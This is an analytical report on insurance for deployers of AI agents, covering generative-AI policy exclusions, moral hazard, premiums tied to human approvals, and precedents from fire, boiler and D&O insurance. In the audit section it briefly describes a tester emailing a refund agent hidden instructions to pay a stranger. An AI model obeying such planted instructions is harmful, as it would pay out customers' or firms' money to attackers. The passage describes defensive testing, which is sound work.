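AIG could seek approval for a clause it did not plan to use because filing a clause does not add it to any policy. Each American state regulates insurance separately, and a licensed insurer generally has to file new policy wording with the state's insurance department. *Analyzing insurance product filings with artificial intelligence and large language models* (Alvarado, Quiñonez and Brown, 2024) describes these filings as public documents that set out new or revised products.

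In some states the regulator must approve a policy form before the insurer uses it, while in others the insurer can use the form once it is filed and the regulator may object later. The regulator mainly checks whether the form complies with state law and whether its wording is misleading or unfair, so approval does not mean the regulator thinks AI losses should go uninsured. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that licensed insurers decline, are largely exempt from filing, so counts of filings leave out most of their exclusions.

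An approved form still changes nothing for a deployer until an underwriter attaches it to that deployer's policy, usually at renewal.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, has the best public count of adoption. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, up from zero a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Supporting filings peaked at 413 in February. An insurer that files one exclusion in ten states presumably creates ten records. A record in force shows only that the insurer is allowed to use the clause.

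PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. Exclusions of all kinds made up 38 percent of the forms in an analysis of more than 40,000 filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

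Nobody seems to have published a count of how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Darryl Smith, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers still had no AI wording. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Both can be true if many insurers have left their policies unchanged while a growing minority have added exclusions.

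No court appears to have interpreted one of these exclusions yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was still no bellwether case. She expects the first disputes to involve professional liability or directors' and officers' policies.

Policyholders can make two arguments for coverage. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and takes the new exclusions as a strong sign that insurers believe their existing policies cover AI. The second argument is weaker because an insurer can reply that it only wanted to remove doubt. That argument also helps only firms whose policies still lack the exclusion.

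### One deletion under four policies

Suppose an accounting firm stores its clients' records and lets an AI agent delete duplicates. The agent mistakenly deletes a restaurant chain's ledgers. The firm spends $60,000 trying to recover them, and the chain successfully claims $400,000 from the firm for rebuilding its accounts and for lost business. The firm has four insurance policies, each with a $25,000 retention and a limit that exceeds these losses.

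If a business's AI agent deletes data, the business's general liability policy probably pays nothing, with or without an AI exclusion. Standard policies cover damage to tangible property and do not count electronic data as tangible. Karg (2026) observes in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* that many businesses have assumed otherwise for years. The ISO exclusion, CG 40 47, would matter if the deletion led to a physical injury. For example, if an agent deleted a building's elevator maintenance records and an elevator later failed, the exclusion could remove cover for an injured passenger's claim.

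Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in the firm's services, so it fits this loss best. If the policy does not mention AI, the insurer would probably pay $375,000 of the chain's claim, but if it contains Berkley's exclusion, the insurer would pay nothing.

Cyber insurance might help with the firm's own $60,000 loss, but only if the policy covers accidental deletion as well as attacks. Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* found that cyber insurers were still willing to cover AI-related losses while other insurers added exclusions. However, its examples are frauds in which an attacker uses AI, so they don't show whether cyber insurers would cover an agent's own mistake. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that insurers are also moving to cap coverage for AI losses in cyber policies.

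Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, so it would not normally pay a client's claim about bad service. But investors might also sue the directors for $1 million, alleging that they had falsely described the agent as closely supervised. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that these policies may cover claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities. Berkley's exclusion would remove that cover, and it could also apply to a company that failed to disclose its use of AI, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025).

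| Policy | Likely payment with no AI wording | Likely payment with AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | $0 | $0 under CG 40 47 |
| Professional liability | $375,000 of the chain's claim | $0 under Berkley's exclusion |
| Cyber | $35,000 of the recovery costs, if the policy covers accidental deletion | At most $10,000, if the insurer caps AI losses at $10,000 |
| Directors' and officers' | $0 for the chain's claim; $975,000 if the investors win $1 million | $0 under Berkley's exclusion |

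The ISO forms make no difference to this loss, although they have attracted a lot of attention. An exclusion in the professional liability policy matters more to a deployer whose agents handle data, money or advice.

### How exclusions affect care

A firm that loses its cover has to pay for its agent's mistakes, which should make it more careful. The effect depends on whether the firm knows about the exclusion and could pay for the loss.

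Suppose the accounting firm could have an employee approve every deletion, for $5,000 a year in wages. This would cut the yearly chance of a $400,000 claim from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. The table leaves out the firm's own recovery costs and assumes the premium does not depend on the approvals.

| The firm's position | Most it expects to pay for one claim | Expected yearly saving from approvals | Does it pay $5,000 for approvals? |
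|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, with a $25,000 retention | $25,000 | $450 | No |
| Uninsured, solvent and aware of the exclusion | $400,000 | $7,200 | Yes |
| Uninsured but unaware of the exclusion | $25,000 | $450 | No |
| Uninsured and aware, with only $100,000 to lose | $100,000 | $1,800 | No |

One argument for exclusions is that a solvent firm that knows it has no cover is more careful here than an insured firm whose premium ignores its safeguards. A firm that doesn't know it has no cover is the worst placed, because it behaves as if it were insured and then has to pay the whole claim. If a firm can't pay in full, its client bears part of the loss.

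Many firms may not know that their policies exclude AI. Lucas finds that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but her claim is plausible, since a busy firm could easily miss a one-page form at the back of a renewal.

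Even a firm that knows about the exclusion gets no insurance benefit from supervising its agents. CG 40 48 contains no exception for work that a person checked, so a firm that checks every deletion loses the same cover as one that checks none. Supervision should still reduce losses, which may be reason enough for a large company to do it. But a small firm that could not survive a $400,000 claim may not accept even a 1-in-500 chance of one, and the only sure way for it to keep its cover is to keep AI out of the work. A blanket exclusion therefore affects whether a firm uses AI much more than how much autonomy it gives an agent once it has decided to use one.

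Firms show little sign so far of retreating from AI. Rosanes cites a survey by the software company ServiceTitan in which 38 percent of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025. Insurers were filing AI exclusions for contractors' policies during the same period. Contractors may have judged that using AI was worth losing the cover, but many may not have known about the exclusions.

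Exclusions could also discourage good record-keeping. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and detailed logs of what a firm's agent did could give the insurer that proof. If the logs were poor, the firm could argue that an employee made the mistake. But poor logs would also make it harder for the firm to notice when an agent has too much access. This effect is only a possibility until disputes reach the courts.

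Better wording could fix some of this. Haynes Boone stresses that policy terms are negotiable, and a deployer could ask for an exception to the AI exclusion for actions that an employee approved. The deployer would then keep its cover by limiting its agent's autonomy. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should encourage careful management of AI instead of excluding AI from cover. A small firm has less bargaining power and may have to buy back the missing cover. PYMNTS reports that stand-alone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

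### AI developers and self-insurance

AI model developers have struggled to buy enough cover too. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to people cited in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), though another person put the figure significantly lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of potential losses from the multibillion-dollar claims against the company. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker OpenAI had hired, said that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

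OpenAI considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that the money would come from the roughly $60 billion OpenAI has raised from investors. OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. Anthropic was already putting its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

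A developer that insures itself knows it will pay for its own losses, so it has the same reason to be careful as the solvent, aware accounting firm. But it has no outside insurer with money at risk and a reason to inspect its safeguards. A captive insurer is owned by the company it insures, so it doesn't bring in an outside insurer unless it buys reinsurance.

The lawsuits that prompted these plans mostly concern copyright, and a developer's exposure to agent errors is different. If an agent deletes a restaurant chain's ledgers, the developer's contract probably leaves the accounting firm with most of the cost. Self-insurance gives the developer little extra reason to prevent that mistake, because the money set aside is mostly for other losses.

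## The case that insurance rewards restraint

The insured accounting firm would not pay an employee to approve its agent's deletions, because its premium was the same either way. Supporters of insurance reply that a competent insurer would charge the firm less if it required this approval.

The general argument is older than AI agents. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurance can make people more careful, although economists usually treat it as a cause of carelessness. They also argued that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. A shorter version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, gives two reasons why insurers would try to reduce risk. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for every loss the customer avoids. And an insurer that finds a cheap precaution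 can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. A government inspector has no such stake in the result. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

In *Insuring AI* (2022), Lior applied the idea to AI, arguing that policy must use insurance as well as liability rules to steer the behavior of the firms involved. Legal scholars had mostly debated which liability rules should govern harm from AI, such as a security robot running over a toddler.

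Much of the later writing comes from people who sell the product. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope insurance can do for AI what they believe Benjamin Franklin's insurance did for fire safety in Philadelphia. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it. The argument also has support outside the industry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "virtuous circle" in which firms adopt safeguards to lower their premiums.

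### Premiums that depend on safeguards

The insurer would pay $375,000 of the accounting firm's $400,000 claim. If the chance of that claim is 1 in 50 a year, the insurer's expected claims are $7,500 a year, and at a 60 percent target loss ratio the premium is $12,500. The $5,000 approvals would cut the chance to 1 in 500, and an accurate premium would fall to $1,250. The firm would save $11,250 in premium and $450 in expected retentions, so it would pay for the approvals.

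An uninsured firm that could afford the whole loss would save only $7,200. The insured firm saves more because its premium also covers the insurer's expenses and profit, though in practice some of those expenses would not fall with the risk. An uninsured firm with only $100,000 to lose would save just $1,800 by approving deletions, but with an accurately priced policy it would save as much as any other insured firm. If insurers can price the risk accurately, insurance could make a small firm much more careful than the threat of a lawsuit would.

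Real discounts are much smaller than the 90 percent in this example. The accounting firm would need about 36 percent off its premium to cover the cost of approvals. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security, which would not be enough. Premiums differ by 40 percent between nuclear plants, and a discount of that size would be just enough.

Insurance also lets each firm decide whether to use approvals, because the insurer can charge more if it goes without them. A regulator who requires approvals has to require them of every firm, including those for which they cost more than they save.

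Flat prices have the opposite effect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates that if every customer pays the same price for a product, low-risk users of document and web agents subsidize users of financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. The low-risk users then leave. The paper proposes tying premiums to controls that an insurer can audit before any loss, and it argues for putting human oversight where it reduces expected claims. Accurate prices would therefore favor restraint only for some tasks. A firm might pay almost no extra premium to let an agent sort invoices unsupervised, but a much larger one to let it pay them. The paper's method covers only agents with specified tasks and permissions.

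### Conditions and inspections

An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of cover. One candidate is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues describe as a best practice. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An airline's agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings and issues refunds does all three. The airline could comply by having an employee issue the refunds.

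Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers often accept the answers on an application without checking them and investigate only the customers who later file a claim. Suppose an airline states that an employee approves every refund above $1,000, and its AI agent then pays out $40,000 by mistake. If the logs show that someone switched off the approvals in March, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. This encourages honest answers at little expense to the insurer, but it also punishes firms that misunderstood the question.

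Audits can catch the problem before it causes a loss. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds, with time for repairs in between. In the first round, a tester might send the refund agent an email with hidden instructions to pay a stranger. If the agent obeys, the airline can restrict the agent's payments before the second round. An airline that does nothing would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

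A firm can change an agent's permissions the day after an audit, so insurers also want tests every few months and, eventually, data from the companies that supply the models. That data could show whether the firm had turned off a content filter, whether its approval steps were working, and whether a customer service agent had started giving financial advice, which the insurer never agreed to cover.

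Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that this kind of attention reduces losses. During the ransomware surge of 2020, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. In a German survey, insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Both results fit the view that insurers improved their customers' security, but they would also appear if the better insurers had picked safer customers or if safer firms were more likely to buy insurance.

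### Claims data and research

A single deployer sees too few serious errors to learn much from them. An insurer with thousands of customers sees more, and insurers that pool their claims see more still. Suppose ten insurers each handle one claim in which a coding agent deleted a database along with its backups, because the same password opened both. Each insurer might blame bad luck. If they pooled their claims, they would notice the pattern and could require customers to keep a separate password for backups.

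Malpractice insurers have shared data on anesthesia claims, but insurers entering a new market usually prefer to keep their data to themselves. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership until 2021. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to have less reason for secrecy, because data on agents goes out of date within months and error rates are of little use to attackers. They also note that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers, and pooling claims data cannot reveal these errors if nobody notices them and files a claim.

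Insurers may also pay for research that no single customer would fund. The Cato Institute article gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Lojack also deters thefts of other people's cars, so owners buy too few transmitters, and insurers often offer a 20 percent discount to correct this.

The equivalent for agents might be a filter that stops one firm's agent from passing malicious instructions to another's. An airline that installed it would protect its suppliers as well as itself, and an insurer that covered them all would benefit from the protection of each. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund such defenses jointly. They estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time, so even a modest research budget could make a difference.

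### Refusal to insure and customers' contracts

An insurer can turn a customer away altogether. The Institute for Law & AI explains that underwriters look for "good risk", which means studying an applicant's culture and habits as well as its systems. A start-up that wants to let an agent trade with no loss limit, and has nobody in charge of stopping it, might find that no insurer will cover the company.

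*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes the strongest claim for this power. It proposes a certification scheme under which insurers could deny cover to uncertified AI systems, and argues that an uninsurable system would be "commercially unusable". That claim is too strong for most agents today. A firm does not generally need insurance to run one, so the start-up could launch uninsured.

An insurer's refusal to cover an agent could matter if customers' contracts required vendors to be insured. Trout and colleagues point out that firms often need insurance to do business, and that financiers will not lease aircraft to an uninsured airline. A hospital could similarly require the vendor of a scheduling agent to carry $5 million of AI liability cover. A vendor that would not otherwise have bought insurance would then have to satisfy an underwriter, and might have to limit which appointments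 its agent can cancel.

The firms that most need restraining may be the least likely to buy cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, cites research that overconfident people buy less insurance than they should, and that technology founders tend to be unusually confident and tolerant of risk. Customers can get these founders to buy cover by requiring it in their contracts.

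However, a vendor that needs only a certificate of insurance may buy the cheapest policy, so the hospital's contract should specify which agent errors the policy must cover and require notice if the cover lapses.

Such clauses are practical only if vendors can get the cover. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that cover will be available because AI insurance will grow from small beginnings, as cyber insurance did.

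### Making the lesson of a failure last

People find it hard to stay worried about rare events. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes this partly to people judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. Managers also tend to hold a post for only a few years, so they have little reason to spend money preventing an accident that will probably happen after they leave. When PocketOS lost its databases in April 2026, other firms presumably checked what their own coding agents could delete. Two years later, a new head of engineering who wants faster releases may not know why a restriction exists.

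Insurance could preserve the lesson by including the loss in the premium. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms whose coding agents can delete live databases, and each year one of them loses $2 million to a deletion. Ignoring retentions, this adds $2,000 to each firm's expected claims and about $3,333 to its premium. A firm with such an agent pays this every year, whether or not a deletion has been in the news, until it removes the permission. If the application form also asks about the permission, someone at the firm has to think about it at every renewal.

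Fire insurance shows how long such a record can last. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities on their fire protection, using a schedule derived from one written in 1915. The score depends on things like water supply and firefighters' training, and a better score lowers property premiums whether or not anyone in town remembers a particular fire.

Water supply has mattered to firefighting for more than a century, but AI agents change every few months. Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to affect pricing and standards, and that much of it will be out of date by then. An insurer could charge for a fault that newer agents no longer have while ignoring the faults that replaced it.

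### Fire, boilers, wiring and cars

Supporters rely heavily on historical examples to argue that insurance can reward restraint. Insurers helped in each of the main examples, but lawmakers and engineers were usually working on the same problem.

Franklin organized a volunteer fire company in 1736 and helped to found a fire insurer, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit insurance with solving the city's fire crisis by rewarding safer building, but this overstates its role because the volunteer company came first. The Contributionship's later history also shows the limits of refusing coverage. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because it considered the trees a fire hazard, and by 1784 a rival had opened to insure those houses.

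Modern fire insurers have worked more closely with government. Private organizations write model building codes, which have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. CSIS argues that governments almost always adopt them because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that updated codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. The estimate is good evidence for building codes, but it does not show how many towns would have adopted them without the insurers' grading.

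The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is probably the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, because its inspectors examined machines that customers were already running. It opened in 1866 and is now HSB, the Munich Re company that sells AI cover to small businesses. It sold inspection and insurance together, so it had to pay if a boiler it had examined exploded. But inspections by insurers were not enough to stop boiler explosions. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state then wrote rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its boiler code in 1915.

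When electricity brought new fire hazards, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to test equipment and write standards. No law required manufacturers to meet the standards at first, but insurers and shops came to expect the UL mark, and electrical codes later required certified products. Trout and colleagues give the example of devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. UL issued a standard for them in 1996, and the American electrical code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

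Insurers can take only indirect credit for that fall of about 27 percent. They created UL but no longer fund it, engineers designed the devices, and the code required builders to install them. The example does support the more modest claim that insurers can start an institution that others find worth keeping.

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Insurers also lobbied for mandatory airbags. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and much of the improvement came from design changes that the ratings prompted. They also say that the institute contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, though it was founded in 1959 and could only have affected the later part of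 that fall.

The crash tests worked mainly by embarrassing manufacturers and informing buyers. A similar institute for AI agents could publish how often each agent obeys hidden instructions, and vendors would compete to improve their scores. That would make agents safer, but each deployer would still decide how much to let its agent do. Deployers might even stop requiring approvals for the agents that scored best because of the ratings. Boiler inspections are better evidence that an insurer can influence how a customer uses a machine.

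### Inspectors paid by their customers

A deployer chooses its insurer, pays it and can leave at renewal, so an insurer that inspects too strictly may lose the customer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to a similar arrangement for certifying AI companies. A Connecticut law creates a pilot that lets the state approve up to five private organizations to certify AI companies, and a certificate would help a company defend itself in court. Under such schemes, the developer typically picks and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

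Supporters answer that an insurer, unlike an auditor, pays the claims on the risks it assesses. Suppose the accounting firm says that an employee approves every deletion when nobody does. An auditor who misses this still keeps the fee, but an insurer that misses it charges $1,250 for a risk with expected claims of $7,500 and loses at least $6,250 a year on average. For this reason, AI Frontiers proposes mandatory insurance as the remedy. Trout and colleagues likewise argue that the firms in Britain's AI assurance industry, which number more than 500 by some estimates, have little money at stake if their assessments are wrong.

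This is a good answer when the inspector and the insurer are the same company, as they were with steam boilers. In AI insurance they often are not, since Armilla and AIUC sell policies whose losses other insurers pay. A seller that earns a commission on each premium has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a certifier does. The insurers that pay the losses can reduce the problem by making the commission depend on later claims.

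Competition can also weaken an insurer that carries its own risk. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters lose the leverage to demand safeguards when insurers compete hard for customers. They believe this delayed the spread of basic security controls before the ransomware surge. A lenient insurer gains customers immediately, while the claims may not arrive until much later.

Even a strict insurer mostly needs accurate information about an agent, and does not always need the agent to be restrained. If the accounting firm admits that nobody approves deletions, the insurer can charge the full $12,500 and still expect a profit. The firm may be happy to pay. Approvals save it $11,700 a year, so if they cost $15,000 a year in wages instead of $5,000, the firm would let its agent delete files unsupervised.

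## The case that insurance changes little or encourages delegation

The case for insurance depends on insurers knowing how closely a firm supervises its agents. Sceptics doubt that most insurers will find out, or will do much if they do.

### Moral hazard and observed care

In 1979 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when an insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. In a simplified version of his model, a firm spends x on care and then has an accident costing L with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. (The simplification leaves out the firm's dislike of risk, which is why it buys insurance in the first place.) An uninsured firm that can afford the loss chooses x to minimize

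x + p(x)L

It keeps spending until another dollar of care would save less than a dollar of expected losses. Now suppose an insurer pays q of the loss, in return for a premium that it sets without seeing x. Nothing the firm does will change the premium, so the firm minimizes

x + p(x)(L − q)

Under full cover q equals L, the second term disappears, and the firm does best by spending nothing on care. If the insurer can see x, it can instead charge a premium of p(x)q. The firm's total cost is then

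x + p(x)(L − q) + p(x)q = x + p(x)L

This equals the uninsured firm's cost, so the firm takes as much care as it would without insurance. An insurer that cannot see x can still restore part of the incentive by leaving the firm with a retention, here L − q.

Approvals cost the accounting firm $5,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $400,000 claim by 1.8 percentage points. If the insurer doesn't lower the premium for them, they save the firm money on average only when the retention exceeds about $278,000. The policy would then pay at most $122,000 of the claim, which is not much use to a small firm that bought insurance because it could not survive a large loss.

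Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, are prominent critics of the idea that insurers regulate safety. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they argue that a retention, the part of a loss the policyholder pays, is an absence of insurance, so insurers should get no credit for the care it produces. The article cites a large health insurance experiment as evidence that even a small retention can have an outsized effect. But patients face a charge each time they seek care, while a firm might decide on approvals once and then forget about them. If the firm has a 1-in-50 chance of a claim each year, a $25,000 retention costs it an average of $500 a year.

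### Why insurers may not reduce losses

Abraham and Schwarcz object that much of what insurers require only offsets carelessness that insurance itself causes, though supporters tend to credit insurers with all of it. A solvent accounting firm that knew it was uninsured would pay for human approval of its AI agent's actions. If it bought a policy that cost the same with or without approvals, dropped them, and then restored them because the insurer insisted, it would be exactly as careful as before it bought insurance.

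*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts this test and concedes much to the sceptics, although its author works for AIUC. It argues that insurers can make a firm more careful than it would be without insurance only where something else already makes the firm careless. Firms already have reason to avoid errors that hurt their own customers, because those customers may leave, so the article expects insurers to add little there. Mistaken refunds are errors of this kind. The article also cites research finding that insurance for small, frequent pollution releases sometimes made firms less careful and at best made them slightly more careful. It argues that insurance has much more potential to help prevent rare disasters that harm outsiders.

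Even where there is room for improvement, an insurer needs to know what to ask for. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, develop this objection for AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They point out that the law does not require firms to report many AI incidents, such as an agent transferring funds incorrectly, so insurers see few of them. Insurers may also be unable to tell what role the AI played in a loss, and past claims may be a poor guide to the risks of newer agents.

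Insurers also struggle to assess individual customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, write that cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires that miss important details. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to enable it on some old accounts. An airline could truthfully answer that an employee approves every refund, even if the employee approves 400 an hour without reading them. Most cyber insurers therefore base prices mainly on a customer's revenue and industry, so customers learn that spending on safety will not lower their premiums.

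A third difficulty is that insurers often don't know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this partly to the lawyers that insurers provide after a cyber incident. These lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court.

Insurers may still be able to ask for basic safeguards before they know which ones are best. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it but doubt that they can ensure customers maintain it properly. But they also cite an IBM study in which 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked access controls for their AI. The figure does not show how many unbreached companies had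 such controls, but they seem an obvious first requirement.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with driverless cars, whose crashes are visible, and with narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's, so their argument is also narrower than a claim that AI is uninsurable. They would like governments to require firms to report AI incidents, which would give insurers better data too.

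An insurer that could improve a customer's safety may still decide it isn't worth the effort. Inspecting a small firm's agents can cost nearly as much as inspecting a large firm's, for a much smaller premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites industry insiders who say that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. AIUC's advertised maximum is half that, and the accounting firm would buy far less. The article also finds that insurers entering a new market prefer to sell limited cover, do little modelling and wait for claims to come in. They may also underprice the cover to win customers and collect data sooner.

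Specialist insurers are the best answer to this argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that even the sceptics accept that niche insurers can reduce losses effectively. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. AIUC and Armilla specialize in AI and could spread the cost of learning about a popular agent over all the customers that use it. But they would still have to inspect thousands of differently configured deployments, whereas American Nuclear Insurers has a small number of very large customers.

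A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. After *Moffatt*, Air Canada's insurer could have helped it correct its chatbot, or advised it to submit the full terms of its tariff in the next case. The legal advice would be cheaper and might reduce payouts, but the chatbot would give passengers just as many wrong answers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research showing that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. It argues for clearer and stricter liability, which would reduce the gains from legal tactics and make preventing errors the better investment.

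*The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and argues that insurers might deliberately preserve long-term risks, since nobody buys insurance against a risk that no longer exists. This seems unlikely to matter much for AI agents soon. When several insurers compete, an insurer that left its customers' agents unsafe would pay the extra claims itself but share any future demand with its rivals.

### Interviews with directors' liability insurers

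Directors' and officers' insurance should be a favorable setting for insurers to influence their customers, because a single claim can be very expensive. Large public companies often carry coverage limits above $100 million. In 2005, a public company had about a 2 percent chance of facing a shareholder class action, and the average settlement exceeded $24 million.

For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the business between late 2004 and early 2006 to find out what insurers did about this risk. More than half were underwriters. The others included actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and the corporate managers who buy the policies. The sample was not random, because it began with referrals from leaders of a professional society. But two insurers held over half the market for primary cover, so a few well-placed people could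 describe much of it.

The underwriters did try to identify badly run companies by meeting executives and looking for arrogance and excessive risk-taking. One underwriter asked a manufacturer's chief financial officer whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer, and the CFO replied, "It was a small aquifer." The underwriter concluded that someone who explained problems away like this would eventually cost the insurer a lot of money.

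These judgments affected prices. Underwriters calculated a starting price from the company's stock market value and other measures, then applied discounts and surcharges. At one insurer, a company with a very poor board score paid 10 to 20 percent more. A broker estimated that an underwriter's judgment could raise or lower the price by 40 percent. If AI insurers adjusted prices this much for approval settings, the sceptics would be wrong to say that premiums ignore those settings.

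Baker and Griffith give several reasons to doubt that this pricing improved companies' behavior. Actuaries suspected that underwriters applied their credits and debits inconsistently. The difference in premiums between good and bad companies may also have been too small to matter to a large corporation. Shareholder suits almost always settled within the policy limits, which held down the cost of the worst conduct and narrowed that difference further.

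A companion article, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007), found that insurers did not monitor a company's governance once the policy had begun, and did not manage the cost of defending claims. It attributes this partly to the fact that managers buy the cover for their own benefit while shareholders bear its cost, so managers have little interest in an insurer that would supervise them. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on a later book by Baker and Griffith, says the book found that premiums do not vary with risk. The 2007 interviews do not support so strong a conclusion, since those underwriters at least tried to charge for risk.

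Verstein (2022) offers another explanation in *Changing Guards*. An insurer can tolerate bad governance if it expects to recoup its losses from the same company in later years, so Verstein proposes making companies change insurers regularly. The prospect of repaying those losses may not make a company careful, because the executives responsible for the misconduct may have left by then. Likewise, a manager who stops requiring approval for refunds issued by an airline's AI agent could be promoted for the savings before the premium goes up.

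AI insurers might be better than directors' insurers at observing their customers, because an agent's logs can show whether an employee approved a particular refund, while "character" is hard to measure. It is less clear whether they will want to, since nothing stopped directors' insurers from asking for updates during the year. According to The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006), thoughtful outsiders repeatedly ask why these insurers don't require preventive measures, as property insurers do.

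### Competition for customers

One answer is that demanding insurers lose business. An underwriter told Baker and Griffith that in a competitive market, someone else would cover a company without asking "the hard question". A broker said one insurer gave good deals on difficult customers at the end of the month if it had missed its sales target. Most of the interviews took place toward the end of a period of high prices and strict underwriting that followed scandals such as Enron, and one broker said attention to governance was already fading.

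Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same pressure in AI insurance, because brokers and customers prefer quick assessments that don't intrude on their business. Klaimee promises cover, an evaluation and certification in under 24 hours, which suggests that speed is already a selling point.

Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer that makes its customer safer may not keep the benefit, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses too. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 helping the accounting firm design an approval step. The step reduces the insurer's expected claims by $6,750 a year, so the insurer would recover its money in about 18 months if the premium stayed the same. But at the first renewal, a rival that has spent nothing can offer the firm a lower premium. If the firm leaves, the first insurer has lost $3,250 on the step. The firm might also decide it is now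 safe enough to go without insurance.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can win customers by requiring cheap precautions. Their argument is strongest when the insurer can easily check the precaution and recover its own costs within the policy period. Requiring separate passwords for backups might meet both conditions. Redesigning a firm's approvals probably would not, unless the insurer charged for the work or the customer signed up for several years.

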